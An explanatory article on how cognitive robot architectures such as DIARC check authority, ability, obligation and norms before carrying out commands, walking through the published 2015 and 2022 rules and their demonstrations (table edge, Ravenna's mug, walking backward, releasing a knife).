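# How cognitive robot architectures check norms and permissions before acting

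## What a norm check is and where it sits in a robot's software

A cognitive robot architecture is software that joins a robot's perception, language, memory, reasoning, planning and action into one system. Some of these architectures include a norm check, which works out whether a commanded action would break a norm before the robot carries it out. A norm is a rule about what the robot must, may or must not do. A care robot might have a norm against handing out medicine without a supervisor's consent, and an office robot might have one against taking photographs in the washroom. If the action would break a norm, the robot can refuse or look for another way to do the job.

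Much of the published work on norm checks concerns DIARC (Distributed, Integrated, Affect, Reflection, Cognition), an architecture that Matthias Scheutz's Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory develops at Tufts University. The problem also comes up in assessing robots already in use. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for deployed autonomous systems, grades them on "safety and constraint adherence", sets a mandatory minimum for that grade, and gives its central question as "can the system recognize when it should not act?"

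### The path of a command

Suppose a person says "give me the mug" to a robot running DIARC. In the configuration that Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021) describe in *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, speech recognition first turns the sound into text. A parser turns the text into logical predicates, roughly give(robot, speaker, X) and mug(X), where X is a placeholder because the parser cannot determine which mug the speaker means. A pragmatics component then applies rules about polite phrasing. These rules have little effect on a direct command like this one, but they would convert "could you give me the mug?", literally a question about the robot's abilities, into a request. Reference resolution then replaces X with a particular mug, using information about nearby objects from the robot's cameras and stored knowledge.

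The dialogue component now holds something like want(speaker, do(self, φ)), where φ is the state the speaker wants, namely that the speaker has the mug. The robot has understood the command but has not yet accepted it. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) takes two terms for this from a thesis by J. J. Schlöder. "Weak uptake" means understanding what a speaker intends, and "strong uptake" means agreeing to it. A norm check helps decide whether the robot moves from weak uptake to strong uptake.

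In their version of DIARC the dialogue component makes three queries:

1. It queries the goal manager, the component that accepts goals, finds or assembles the actions that achieve them, and supervises their execution. If the goal manager has no script or plan for φ, the robot replies that it does not know how to do that.
2. It queries the belief component, which stores facts and rules and draws inferences from them. The query is whether goal(self, φ, P) follows from what the component holds, P being a priority. If it does not follow, the robot refuses and gives a reason.
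3. It queries the goal manager again for the status of the goal, which may have failed in the meantime, for example because a sensor reported a hazard. If nothing has failed, the robot answers "okay".

The goal manager then runs the actions: go to the table, grasp the mug, carry it over, let go. Each action comes from a component that can perform it and may specify its preconditions (what must hold before the action starts) and effects.

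Most preconditions have nothing to do with norms. One baseline method in *RAIDER* (2025), a paper on how robots detect and recover from actions that cannot go ahead, lets a robot pick up an object only if the object is present, the robot is holding nothing, and any closable place containing the object is open. A mug could pass all of these tests and still belong to somebody who has told the robot to leave it alone. A norm check adds tests for ownership, authority, harm and similar concerns. It can use the same mechanism, with "this action is permissible" listed as a precondition alongside "the gripper is empty".

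### Where the check can go

The earliest point at which a robot can check norms is when its belief component decides whether to adopt a goal, which is where Briggs and Scheutz put their check. If the stored rules and facts do not support adopting the goal, the goal manager never receives it and the robot does not plan for it. This check takes little computation, but it covers only the goal, not the means of reaching it. For example, "the speaker has the mug" may be a harmless state that the robot can reach only by opening a colleague's locker.

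A check made while the robot plans would catch the problem with the locker. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal and rejects any sequence that includes a forbidden step, so it either finds an acceptable sequence or determines that there is none. Jackson and colleagues built their system partly for this reason. They point out that the 2015 check caught only commands that broke a norm through immediate action, and did not plan ahead to consider what the robot would have to do later.

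The robot can also check each step just before taking it, as in DIARC's first experiments with norms. In *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), Scheutz and Malle modified the Action Manager, the component that carried out action scripts at the time. Each script receives a set of impermissible actions when it starts, and the Action Manager compares every action in the script with that set. If it finds a match, it searches for a permissible substitute, requesting a whole new plan if necessary. If it finds none, a moral reasoner, if the robot has one, evaluates whether leaving the action undone would be worse than doing it. The reasoner can recommend an override, without which the script fails.

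Scheutz and Malle also let scripts include a set of impermissible states, because it is often easier to name a bad outcome than to list every action that could lead to it. This made the check much harder. The software can look up an action in a list, but it has to prove that an intended state implies none of the forbidden ones, and that reasoning may never terminate. They had no settled way to limit the reasoning. The set of impermissible actions could in principle vary with context too, but Jackson and colleagues report that the goal manager they started from treated a forbidden action as forbidden everywhere, because the robot could not continuously perceive its context.

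All of these are pre-execution checks, even the last, which runs while a script is under way but before the step in question. The Action Manager separately monitors the script as it runs, tracking its state and storing a trace of what happened, including where it tried alternatives and where the reasoner proposed overrides. A monitor can detect that the mug has slipped, and with suitable sensors it might stop the arm because a child has walked into its path. But by then the action has begun, and it is too late to prevent some harms, such as a spilled drink or a photograph already taken. A pre-execution check happens earlier, but it must rely on what the robot knows or can predict beforehand.

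### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Norms give an action one of three statuses. Under an obligation the robot must do it, under a prohibition it must not, and under a permission it may. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with these notions, can take one of them as basic and define the others through negation. With O for "obligatory", P for "permitted", F for "forbidden" and ¬ for "not", the textbook equivalences are:

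- O(x) = ¬P(¬x)
- F(x) = ¬P(x) = O(¬x)

So if the robot is obliged to return the mug, it is not permitted not to return it.

Jackson and colleagues write a norm as C ⟹ op(x), where C is a context, op is "obligatory", "forbidden" or "permitted", and x is a set of states or actions. They translate this for the planner into a constraint on every step of the plan. "In C, x is obligatory" becomes "there is no step at which C holds and x does not", and "in C, x is forbidden" becomes "there is no step at which C and x both hold". Replacing x with "not x" in the prohibition formula gives the obligation formula, as the textbook requires. They supply no formula for permission, and the planner hardly needs one, because a permission rules nothing out. The planner therefore treats an action that a norm expressly allows the same as one that no norm mentions.

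DIARC's 2015 rule for adopting a goal departs from textbook deontic logic by treating "obligatory" and "not permitted not to" as two separate conditions.

Programs that reason from stored rules often also use negation as failure, a convention that treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it. If nothing in the robot's memory implies that the mug is Anna's, the robot concludes that it is not. This keeps reasoning manageable, since nobody could list everything that is false, but it gives the robot a definite answer even when it lacks information. With norms, the effect depends on how the engineer phrases the rule. "Act unless the action is provably forbidden" allows every action the rule-writer forgot to cover, while "act only if the action is provably permitted" blocks them all.

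### Why researchers began building norm checks

Briggs and Scheutz name two earlier proposals. In 2006, Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello argued for writing a robot's ethical code in formal logic, so that the robot could prove an action permissible before taking it. In 2009, Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech proposed an architecture for military robots that would withhold lethal force where the laws of war forbid it. In Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, Gordon Briggs credits Arkin with much of the initial work. Researchers have done similar work on software agents without bodies. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews several designs in which agents represent norms explicitly and decide whether to comply.

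In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), the psychologist Bertram Malle and Scheutz proposed that any robot that collaborates with, looks after or helps people "must have moral competence". They divided it into four parts: a system of norms with the language to communicate about them, moral cognition and affect, moral decision making and action, and moral communication. A norm check belongs mainly to the third part, though it cannot run without the first.

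Their standing example is an elder-care robot. It looks after a largely immobile person at home, with duties to keep that person's pain as low as possible and to get a remote supervisor's permission before giving any medication. One morning the person is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot knows that the drug is appropriate and would have no medical side-effects, but the wireless connection is down and it cannot reach the supervisor. Scheutz and Malle put the case into deontic logic, in outline as follows:

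1. If the robot lacks permission to give the drug, it is obliged not to give it.
2. If the person is in pain, the robot is obliged to give it.
3. The robot lacks permission.
4. The person is in pain.

Statements 1 and 3 imply that the robot is obliged not to give the drug, and statements 2 and 4 imply that it is obliged to give it. It cannot do both. The four statements contradict one another only if we add a further principle, such as that obligations are always consistent or that "ought" implies "can".

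Scheutz and Malle suggest that "ought implies can" might also resolve the conflict. The robot cannot obtain permission, so it has no obligation to obtain it. On their suggestion, it may then also drop the ban on unapproved medication (statement 1) and record this reasoning for the supervisor. Using the principle to drop the ban looks doubtful, because the robot can still withhold the drug when a broken connection prevents it from getting permission. The robot therefore needs another basis for deciding which duty takes priority.

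Scheutz argues in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* that a list of forbidden actions is not enough. A robot that skips every listed action may end up doing nothing, which may itself be wrong. If "do nothing" is added to the list, the robot has to choose the best unlisted action, and there may not be one. It could then fall back on the action with the highest utility, but this helps only if its utilities reflect how serious each wrong is. Building moral penalties into the utilities raises the problem of how to combine them with ordinary factors such as energy use. A robot should not leave a badly wounded person waiting for help because carrying them would use too much energy. This is a good argument about dilemmas, but it is weaker against using lists for the many commands that break one clear rule and have an easy alternative.

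Scheutz and Malle argue more broadly that any ordinary decision affecting several people can turn into a dilemma of this sort, because the outcomes can be assigned so that each option harms somebody. This shows that dilemmas can arise anywhere, but not how often they do, which matters to anyone deciding whether to deploy such a robot. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, sees some benefit in trying to build ethical robots but thinks it more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence. Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* that robots that take spoken commands and can reason morally will "inevitably" receive commands that might violate norms. Both positions can be right about different robots. A care robot that handles medication is hard to shield from such commands, and Sharkey would advise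 against giving it that job.

### The rival designs

Human norms are hard to represent in a program. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), which presents a later version of their framework, Malle and Scheutz describe these norms as specific to context, continually updated, and ranked in an order that changes with the setting. Robot designs differ in how much of this they try to capture.

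- Briggs and Scheutz have the robot prove, from stored rules about roles and harm, that it should adopt the commanded goal.
- Jackson and colleagues turn norms into constraints that every step of a plan must satisfy.
- Other systems give norms weights, so that a robot which cannot obey all of them can choose the least serious violation.
- A robot can also take its norms from conversation, adding or revising a rule when a person states one.
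- Malle and Scheutz, in *Learning How to Behave*, favour robots that learn norms, on the ground that nobody could program them all in advance.
- Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield proposed an architecture in which the robot simulates the outcomes of its possible actions and compares them before choosing.

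## Deciding whether to adopt a commanded goal: the 2015 DIARC rules

In the 2015 version of DIARC, the belief component determines whether the robot adopts a goal a speaker gives it. Briggs and Scheutz wrote and published all seven logical rules for this decision, so a reader can work through most of the robot's reasoning by hand.

Briggs and Scheutz started from felicity conditions, a linguists' term for the circumstances in which it makes sense to carry out a request. They list five conditions for a robot to consider before agreeing to do X: whether it knows how to do X, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do so now given its other goals, whether its social role obliges it to, and whether doing X would violate a normative principle. Until then, most robots that could refuse a command did so only because they lacked the knowledge or ability to carry it out. Briggs and Scheutz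 wanted one architecture that could address all five conditions. The seven rules cover social role and normative principle, and the goal manager handles most of the rest.

### The central rule

The rule for adopting a goal is:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the robot, φ is the state the speaker wants, ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The robot adopts φ as a goal if it is obliged to achieve φ and is not permitted to leave φ undone.

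The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the textbook scheme, in which the two conditions are equivalent. Under that scheme, the part about permission would be redundant, and the central rule would reduce to "adopt any goal you have an obligation to achieve".

DIARC keeps the conditions apart because it derives them from different sources. The robot derives its obligations from who is speaking, and its permission to decline from whether the goal is dangerous. In the published rules, "obl" and "per" are separate predicates, and no rule defines either in terms of the other. If a supervisor orders the robot to walk off a table, it can prove both that it is obliged to do so and that it is permitted not to. DIARC can hold both statements, although they contradict each other in textbook logic, and the central rule resolves the conflict in favour of declining. Briggs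 and Scheutz describe the permission condition in much the same way, as a test that there is no "deontic contradiction" about the goal.

In this system, an obligation therefore gives the robot a reason to obey, but danger can cancel it. Briggs and Scheutz add that, in theory, social roles could also generate permissions and ethical principles could generate obligations, but none of the seven rules covers either case. The robot acquires an obligation only when somebody with authority over it wants something, so it has no duty to help an injured person who is not its supervisor.

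The demonstrations make sense only if the ¬ in front of "per" means negation as failure, although Briggs and Scheutz do not use the term. None of the rules can prove that the robot lacks permission to decline, so if ¬ required a proof, the robot would never adopt any goal. To adopt a goal, the robot has to prove that it is obligated and fail to prove that it has permission to decline. It therefore refuses a speaker whose authority it cannot establish, but, as Ackerman notes in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, it treats an act as acceptable if it does not know the act to be dangerous.

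### Obligations from social roles

The robot has an obligation to achieve φ if at least one of its social roles gives it one. Briggs and Scheutz wrote rules for two roles, with β standing for the speaker:

- **Supervisor:** want(β, φ) ∧ isSuperiorOf(β, α) ∧ ¬isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl₁(α, β, φ)
- **Administrator:** want(β, φ) ∧ role(β, adminOf(α)) ∧ isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl₂(α, β, φ)

A supervisor can oblige the robot to pursue any goal that the supervisor states or that the robot infers the supervisor wants, except for certain reserved goals. An administrator can oblige it to pursue those. Briggs and Scheutz describe the administrator's authority as covering both kinds of goal, but their formula for it covers only reserved goals. Under that formula, an administrator could oblige the robot to sit down, which is not a reserved goal, only if the administrator were also recorded as its supervisor.

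One of the demonstrations uses these role rules. A person tells the robot to disable its obstacle detection, and the robot refuses because that person is "not authorized", according to Gephardt Daily's *'I'm Sorry, I Can't Do That'*. Presumably the robot's rules let only administrators switch off a safety sensor.

Briggs and colleagues later described three social mistakes that a robot ought to avoid, and we can use them to test the rules:

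- A stranger in the street tells the robot to follow, and it does. The supervisor rule prevents this, because the stranger is not the robot's superior.
- A care-home resident asks the robot to come to her room when its duty is to stay available in the common area. The rules have no way to limit a supervisor's authority to particular duties or places. If the robot has the resident on record as a superior, it will go, unless an engineer has reserved that goal.
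- A contractor asks for one more plank for the floor, and the robot tears a board off the neighbour's fence. Here the contractor has the authority to ask, and there is nothing wrong with the goal of having another plank. The fault lies in taking somebody else's property to achieve it, and the seven rules cover neither ownership nor the means of reaching a goal.

### Permission to decline because of danger

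The remaining rules connect a physical hazard to a permission. For a robot standing at the edge of a table, the chain runs as follows:

1. If there is no support ahead, and the robot has no exception on record, then moving forward one metre will possibly harm the robot.
2. If achieving a goal will possibly harm any agent, the goal is unsafe.
3. If a goal is unsafe, every agent has permission not to achieve it.

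The rules about unsafe goals are general, but the rule about missing support covers only one hazard and one movement, so an engineer has to write another rule for each further hazard, such as an obstacle or a hot stove. The rules also don't distinguish degrees of "possibly", so they treat a goal with a small chance of scratching the robot as just as unsafe as one that is almost certain to injure a person.

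The exception slot belongs to the rule about missing support. If H stands for "moving forward one metre will possibly harm the robot", the rule has this form:

ahead(noSupport) ∧ ¬∃exception(H) ⇒ H

A person can therefore stop the robot from inferring that it might come to harm without denying that the edge is there. The robot can still believe that it has no support ahead.

Danger permits the robot to decline but does not forbid it to proceed, because no rule leads to obl(α, ¬φ), the form a prohibition would take. This distinction makes no practical difference in the demonstrations. The robot declines whenever it has permission to, because the central rule, the only published rule for adopting a commanded goal, does not apply in those cases.

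It could matter if a goal arrived by some other route. *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture*, by Scheutz, Williams and colleagues, describes a goal manager that receives goals from other components and from itself. The seven rules would not forbid such a goal if it endangered a bystander. The goal manager in that overview separately checks that an action is not forbidden and does not lead to a forbidden state, but this helps only if somebody has already marked the action or state as forbidden.

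Permission to disobey seems about right when only the robot is at risk, since it might reasonably risk damage to fetch something urgent. It seems too weak when people are in danger. If a supervisor orders a robot to pour boiling water over somebody, the robot should have a duty to refuse, but these rules only excuse it from obeying. Briggs and Scheutz come closer to a prohibition in their prose than in their formulas. Their felicity conditions include whether an action would violate a normative principle, and they refer to the "impermissibility" of walking off the edge.

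### The "walk forward" dialogue

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the rules on a Nao, a humanoid robot about 58 centimetres tall. The robot stands on a table, and a speaker tells it to sit down and then to stand up. It has scripts for both actions, the speaker has authority over it, and nothing in its beliefs suggests danger. It answers "okay" each time and complies.

The speaker then tells it to walk forward. The robot takes this to mean that the speaker wants it to have moved one metre. As before, the speaker's role creates an obligation. The robot has no beliefs about whether walking is safe, so it cannot prove that it has permission to decline, and the command passes the belief check. The goal manager receives the goal and starts the walking script, which switches on the robot's sonar to look for hazards. The sonar detects no support ahead. The goal manager marks the goal as failed and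 records in the belief component that there is no support ahead and that this is why the goal failed. The dialogue component looks up the reason, and the robot answers, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead."

The command therefore passed the norm rules, and the refusal came from a hazard test inside an action script. Without that test, the robot would have walked off the table. The published accounts differ slightly on when the test happens. Briggs and Scheutz write that the script activates the sonar to see whether there are hazards, which suggests that the robot has not yet taken a step. In the retelling by Briggs and colleagues, the sensors detect the missing support as the robot proceeds to walk. The later goal manager in Scheutz and colleagues' overview could handle either case, because it tests some conditions before an action starts, monitors others while the action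 runs, and cancels the action if one fails.

The speaker repeats the command. The robot interprets it the same way and has the same obligation, but it now believes there is no support ahead. From this it infers that walking may harm it, that the goal is unsafe, and that it has permission not to achieve the goal. The central rule no longer applies, so the goal manager never receives the goal. The dialogue component proves that the goal is unsafe, and the robot replies, "But, it is unsafe."

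This time the robot refuses because of a norm, which applies only because an earlier attempt supplied the necessary fact. Briggs and Scheutz do not say when the robot discards that fact. If the robot never discarded it, it might still refuse to walk after turning to face the middle of the table.

The speaker now says, "I will catch you," and the robot answers "okay". Briggs and Scheutz end their detailed explanation before this point, so we have to reconstruct how the promise changes the robot's decision. The robot needs to get from the speaker's words to an entry in the exception slot, which takes at least three steps:

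1. It has to interpret the statement. Briggs and Scheutz, in *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond Appropriately*, give a general rule for this: when a speaker states something, the robot infers that the speaker wants it to believe what was said.
2. It has to go on and believe it. They publish no rule for this step. The robot appears to take the speaker's word for it, whereas a version of DIARC from 2022 requires it to trust the speaker.
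3. It has to connect the belief with the danger. It would need a further rule, for example that if somebody will catch the robot, this counts as an exception to the expected harm. The seven rules do not include one.

Briggs and colleagues confirm the result, explaining that with the additional information the belief check no longer indicates potential harm. They do not supply the missing rules. *Strategies and Mechanisms* refers readers to the 2015 paper for details of how new facts can overcome an objection, but there Briggs and Scheutz note only that the rule about missing support allows an exception.

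When the speaker says "walk forward" again, the robot agrees and walks off the table into the speaker's arms. The belief check can now approve the goal because the exception blocks the inference to harm. But if the script switches on the sonar again, it should detect the same missing support and fail, and neither account explains why it doesn't. The script may check the belief component before treating a sonar reading as a reason to fail, or the promise may also disable the hazard test. The difference matters for safety because disabling the test altogether would remove the robot's only means of detecting the edge.

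The speaker has to repeat the command after promising to catch the robot, probably because the robot has deleted the speaker's original wish. The system's flowchart includes a step that removes this wish from the robot's beliefs, apparently after a refusal. The promise would then remove the objection to walking, but the robot would have no wish on record to act on.

*Strategies and Mechanisms* contains a similar dialogue about an obstacle. The speaker tells the robot to go straight. The robot answers "okay" while the goal is in progress, then apologises and refuses when the goal fails. The speaker says that the obstacle is not solid, the robot accepts this, and it walks forward when the speaker repeats the command. This correction is about the current state of the world, whereas a promise to catch the robot is about something the speaker has not yet done, which the robot's sensors cannot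 confirm in advance.

In *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*, published in Scientific American, Briggs and Scheutz themselves call the robot "credulous". They point out that it could detect only hazards ahead of it, and a malicious person could have tricked it into walking off the table and badly damaging itself.

### How far the proofs explain the robot's answers

The best argument for this design is that people can inspect the statements behind the robot's decisions. If the robot refuses to walk, an engineer can follow the derivation from "no support ahead" to "permission to decline", find the step that seems wrong and change it. Ackerman observes that a robot that gives its reason also lets the speaker provide information that might satisfy the failed condition, such as "I will catch you". Briggs and colleagues contrast explicit rules with methods in which a robot learns how to act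 by observing people or asking for their guidance. If a robot learns this way without representing the principles behind its actions, it cannot cite them to justify its decisions.

The 2015 system makes only limited use of this advantage. When the belief check fails, a function in the dialogue component looks up which relevant facts caused the failure, instead of producing the explanation directly from the proof. Briggs and Scheutz wrote this function by hand for particular cases and acknowledge that a more general mechanism would be better. A new norm would therefore probably need a new entry in the lookup before the robot could explain a refusal based on it.

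Some answers also lack a complete proof. The robot refuses a dangerous command because it has proved that it has permission to decline, but it refuses a speaker who lacks authority only because it has failed to prove an obligation. To explain the second kind of refusal, it has to work out which missing fact would have made the difference, and there may be several candidates. When the robot agrees, it can prove that it has an obligation, but it also relies on having found no danger, and the proof does not show whether its rules covered the relevant danger.

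The order of the queries further limits what the robot can explain. It never checks its norms for a goal if it has no script or plan for achieving it, so if someone told it to steal a wallet, it might say only that it doesn't know how.

Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, point out that such an answer may suggest that the robot sees nothing wrong with the request. They studied commands that a robot both should not and could not easily obey. In their experiment, people chose which response they preferred when a Nao was told to push, drop or throw a cup at somebody. The cup was empty or contained water or hot coffee. The results suggest that a robot should consistently include the normative reason when it refuses. The experiment did not test the 2015 system, but a robot that always gave this reason would have to check its norms even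 after establishing that it could not carry out the command.

### Demonstrations and planned tests

The evidence that these rules work consists of demonstrations. Briggs and Scheutz filmed the robot at the table edge, facing an obstacle, and refusing a command based on authority. They called these proof-of-concept interactions and planned two more systematic evaluations.

In one proposed experiment, the researchers would combine many commands with different situations, such as a robot that is busy or has broken arms, and run them through the language system with simulated speech. They would then ask people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate how appropriate, helpful and informative the responses were. In the other, people would command a Nao robot in person to find and knock down towers of soda cans, and the researchers would assess the transcripts and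 the participants' ratings.

The group's later work shows no sign that they ran either evaluation on the goal-adoption rules. *Strategies and Mechanisms* presents another proof-of-concept demonstration. The abstract of Briggs's dissertation, *Toward Dialogue and Reasoning Mechanisms* (2016), describes responses that conform to people's sociolinguistic preferences, but mentions no test of whether the robot adopts the right goals. Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017) ran experiments, but on how people phrase indirect requests and whether the robot's software could interpret them. Briggs and colleagues retell the table-edge dialogue in their 2021 review without adding an evaluation.

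The tower experiment that the group published in 2014 did not test DIARC's rules, though it is easy to mistake for such a test. In it, a robot protested when people told it to knock over a tower it had apparently just built. *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* describes the experiment shortly after the "walk forward" dialogue and reports that 12 of the 23 people who saw the protests left the tower standing. But Briggs and colleagues state that a human operator controlled the robots and that the robots used no moral decision-making. The results show how people responded to the protests, but not whether DIARC's rules would produce a protest at the right time.

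Scheutz, in *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, acknowledges that the programs are "still a long way" from handling the harder cases he describes, which require knowledge of laws, moral norms and etiquette. He also argues that the system already proves that "robots must be able to disobey in order to obey". The demonstrations show only that a robot can refuse a command and later accept it when its designers have written rules for the hazard and for the speaker's reply. They do not measure how often the robot would refuse a harmless command or accept a harmful one outside those prepared cases.

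## Checking authority, ability, obligation and harm in order: DIARC in 2022

The 2015 rules let a robot decline a dangerous goal, but they covered neither other people's property nor whose word the robot should take. A later version of DIARC deals with both. Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022), in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, describe four checks that the robot "will typically consider in order" once it has worked out what a speaker wants:

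1. Authorization: may this person give the robot commands, both in general and in this situation? A traffic guard, for instance, can tell a robot to wait before it crosses the road.
2. Capability: does the robot know how to do the task, can it do the task here and now, and is it likely to succeed? A robot waiter that often fails to pick up cups should not agree to serve coffee.
3. Obligation or permission: does the robot have a duty to do the task, does it owe that duty to this person, and does a more urgent duty come first?
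4. Normative conformity: would doing the task, or refusing it, break an ethical principle or a norm that applies in this setting?

If the command fails a check, the robot refuses and gives the reason. In the 2015 rules, a speaker's authority directly created an obligation. Scheutz and colleagues treat authority and obligation as two questions, because a person who may instruct the robot can still ask for something the robot has no duty to do. They publish no rule for that distinction, but they do publish the main rules behind four short demonstrations, one for each check. The demonstrations used two kinds of robot, the Nao and the PR2, which can see and grasp objects. The robots ran autonomously.

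### The mug that belongs to Ravenna

A person tells a robot called Andy to hand over a mug. Andy's memory holds the fact belongsTo(mug, ravenna) and a rule about property. If U stands for did(A, use(X)), meaning that A uses X, the rule has this form:

belongsTo(X, Y) ∧ ¬past(permitted(Y, A, U)) ⇒ ¬isProper(U)

In words, if X belongs to Y and Y has not previously permitted A to use X, it is not proper for A to use X. Here X is the mug, Y is Ravenna and A is the robot. The robot has no record of Ravenna's permission, so it infers that using the mug would not be proper.

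The rule affects giving only through a precondition of the "give" action, which is that it must be proper for the robot to use the object. The robot has just derived that using the mug is not proper, so the precondition fails and the robot concludes that it may not hand over the mug. It says that it should not do so "because it belongs to Ravenna, and I need Ravenna's permission". The software generates these two reasons by turning the two conditions on the left-hand side of the rule into English. In the 2015 system, Briggs and Scheutz had to write a separate function by hand to look up such reasons.

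Because the rule is about use, it blocks more than "give". Scheutz and colleagues point out that picking up the mug or manipulating it in any other way would also be improper. A rule against handing over other people's things would still let the robot pour coffee into Ravenna's mug or put it away in a cupboard. To enforce the broader ban, an engineer has to connect each of those actions to "use", either by giving the action the same precondition or by adding a rule that, for example, picking something up counts as using it. The published example makes this connection only for "give".

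Treating every use alike can also make the rule too lenient. If Ravenna once let the robot use the mug in order to wash it, the rule no longer stops the robot from giving the mug to a stranger. Her permission never expires either, since the rule requires only that she gave it at some time in the past. The rule can also be too strict. If Ravenna herself asked for the mug but had never permitted the robot to use it, the rule as written would block her request. A fuller version would presumably count an owner's request as permission.

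The precondition requires that using the object be proper, but the robot cannot use the published rules to prove that any use is proper. It must therefore treat a use as proper unless it can prove otherwise, or it could never hand over anything. So the rule protects only property whose owner the robot has on record. If the fence's owner is on record, the rule would prevent the mistake with the neighbour's fence that Briggs and colleagues describe. They add that if the contractor who wanted a plank had asked for one from the fence next door, the robot could have taken the request as implicit consent. The 2022 rule is stricter because it requires permission from the owner, and the contractor does not own the fence.

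Scheutz and colleagues present the mug example as a case of authorization, because the speaker has general authority over the robot but lacks authority for this request. The example would fit equally well under the fourth check, since the robot bases its refusal on a norm about property.

### Walking backward on somebody's word

In the next case, a person tells a robot to walk backward. The precondition for moving backward is that the robot has rear sensors or believes that the area behind it is safe. With sensors, it could look for obstacles, but it would still have to meet a general requirement that the area is safe. This robot has no rear sensors, and nothing in its memory supports the belief that the area is safe, so it replies, "I cannot move back because I do not have rear sensors."

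The person then says that the area behind the robot is safe. Believing this would satisfy the precondition, but DIARC treats believing somebody as an action, which the robot may perform only if it trusts the speaker. The software translates the person's statement into a wish that the robot perform believeFact(human, self, safe(area(behind(self)))). The robot finds no evidence that it should trust the person, so it answers that it cannot know that the area is safe "because I do not trust you", and stays where it is.

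In 2015, by contrast, the robot at the table's edge answered "okay" when the speaker promised to catch it, and Briggs and Scheutz mention no test of whether it trusted that person. A trust precondition would prevent a stranger from persuading the robot to walk off the table, but a trusted person who was mistaken or malicious could still do so. Trust here means that the robot believes the speaker's information is truthful. That suits a report about the floor behind the robot, but it may not be enough for a promise, because a sincere speaker could still be too slow to catch the robot.

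The two robots also make different assumptions when they lack information. Under the 2015 rules, the robot could walk forward unless it knew of a danger, whereas the 2022 robot will not move backward unless it has reason to think the way is clear. The 2022 assumption is safer for a robot that cannot see where it is going, but the robot then depends on finding someone it trusts. The published rules do not cover how a person earns or loses that trust, or whether the robot can trust someone about the floor but not about who owns a mug.

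The trust precondition also makes it hard for the robot to use good advice from strangers. Suppose a stranger in a supermarket tells a robot to take another aisle because this one is blocked. Scheutz and colleagues, who give this example, think the robot should consider whether the advice is good even though the stranger has no authority over it. But the precondition would prevent the robot from accepting that the aisle is blocked unless it could check for itself. Nor could it act on a stranger's warning about a hazard beyond the range of its sensors. One remedy would be to require less trust for a warning than for an assurance, since a robot that wrongly believes a warning usually only has to take a detour.

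### The knife and the ban on unsafe actions

The last demonstration begins with Andy holding a knife. A person standing in front of the robot tells it to raise its arms, and it does, because it can derive no violation from what it knows. The person then tells it to release the knife. This time two rules apply:

1. If the robot's arms are raised, it is holding a knife, and a human is in front of it, then releasing the knife could harm that human.
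2. If an action could harm somebody, the action is unsafe.

All the conditions of the first rule hold, so the robot infers that releasing the knife is unsafe. Every action has the precondition that it must not be unsafe. Releasing the knife does not meet this precondition, so the robot replies, "I should not release it, because releasing it is unsafe."

The second rule closely resembles one from 2015, in which danger only excused the robot from obeying. In the 2022 version, danger makes a precondition fail. If the software tests that precondition, the failure should stop the action no matter who requested it, even if the robot generated the goal itself.

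In three of the four demonstrations, then, the robot refuses because of a failed precondition:

| Action | Precondition | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Give an object | Using the object is proper | The robot proved that using the mug was not proper |
| Move backward | The robot has rear sensors, or believes the area behind it is safe | The robot could establish neither |
| Believe a statement | The robot trusts the speaker | The robot had no evidence for trust |
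| Any action | The action is not unsafe | The robot proved that releasing the knife was unsafe |

Using preconditions lets an engineer add a norm without building a separate moral component, but the engineer has to choose which actions get which preconditions. The safety precondition applies to all actions, including new ones, although the robot still needs rules about the harm a new action can do. In the published example, only "give" has the property precondition. If somebody taught the robot to throw things away and forgot to add that precondition, the robot could put Ravenna's mug in the bin.

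### What the robot misses when it stops early

In 2015, Briggs and Scheutz listed knowledge and ability first, social role fourth and normative principles last. The 2022 list moves authority to the front and keeps norms at the end. Checking authority first makes sense because the robot need not work out how to carry out a stranger's command, and the stranger does not learn what the robot can do.

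The demonstrations do not show the robot following this order, since each command has only one thing wrong with it. Scheutz and colleagues acknowledge that in other situations the four considerations may overlap or even cancel each other out, and that the robot would then need further processing. It is also unclear whether the software runs four distinct stages, because it handles the mug, the missing sensors and the knife through the same precondition mechanism.

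In the capability demonstration, the robot can refuse an action before examining all of its steps. A person asks a wheeled robot to do a squat. It finds no definition of a squat and refuses at once. The person then teaches it one: raise your arms, crouch down, stand up, lower your arms. When the person asks again, the robot goes through the new script step by step, breaking down any step made up of smaller ones, until it reaches one it cannot perform. It refuses because it does not know how to crouch down. If the person had taught it a procedure with a harmful step after the crouch, the robot could have refused without examining that step.

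Hanson and colleagues give an example in which the order of the checks matters. Alice has forgotten her computer and tells a Pepper robot to bring her Bob's backpack so that she can try to guess the password on his laptop. Pepper's arms are too weak to carry a backpack. A robot that checks capability before norms would report only that its arms are too weak, and Alice might conclude that a stronger robot would have helped her.

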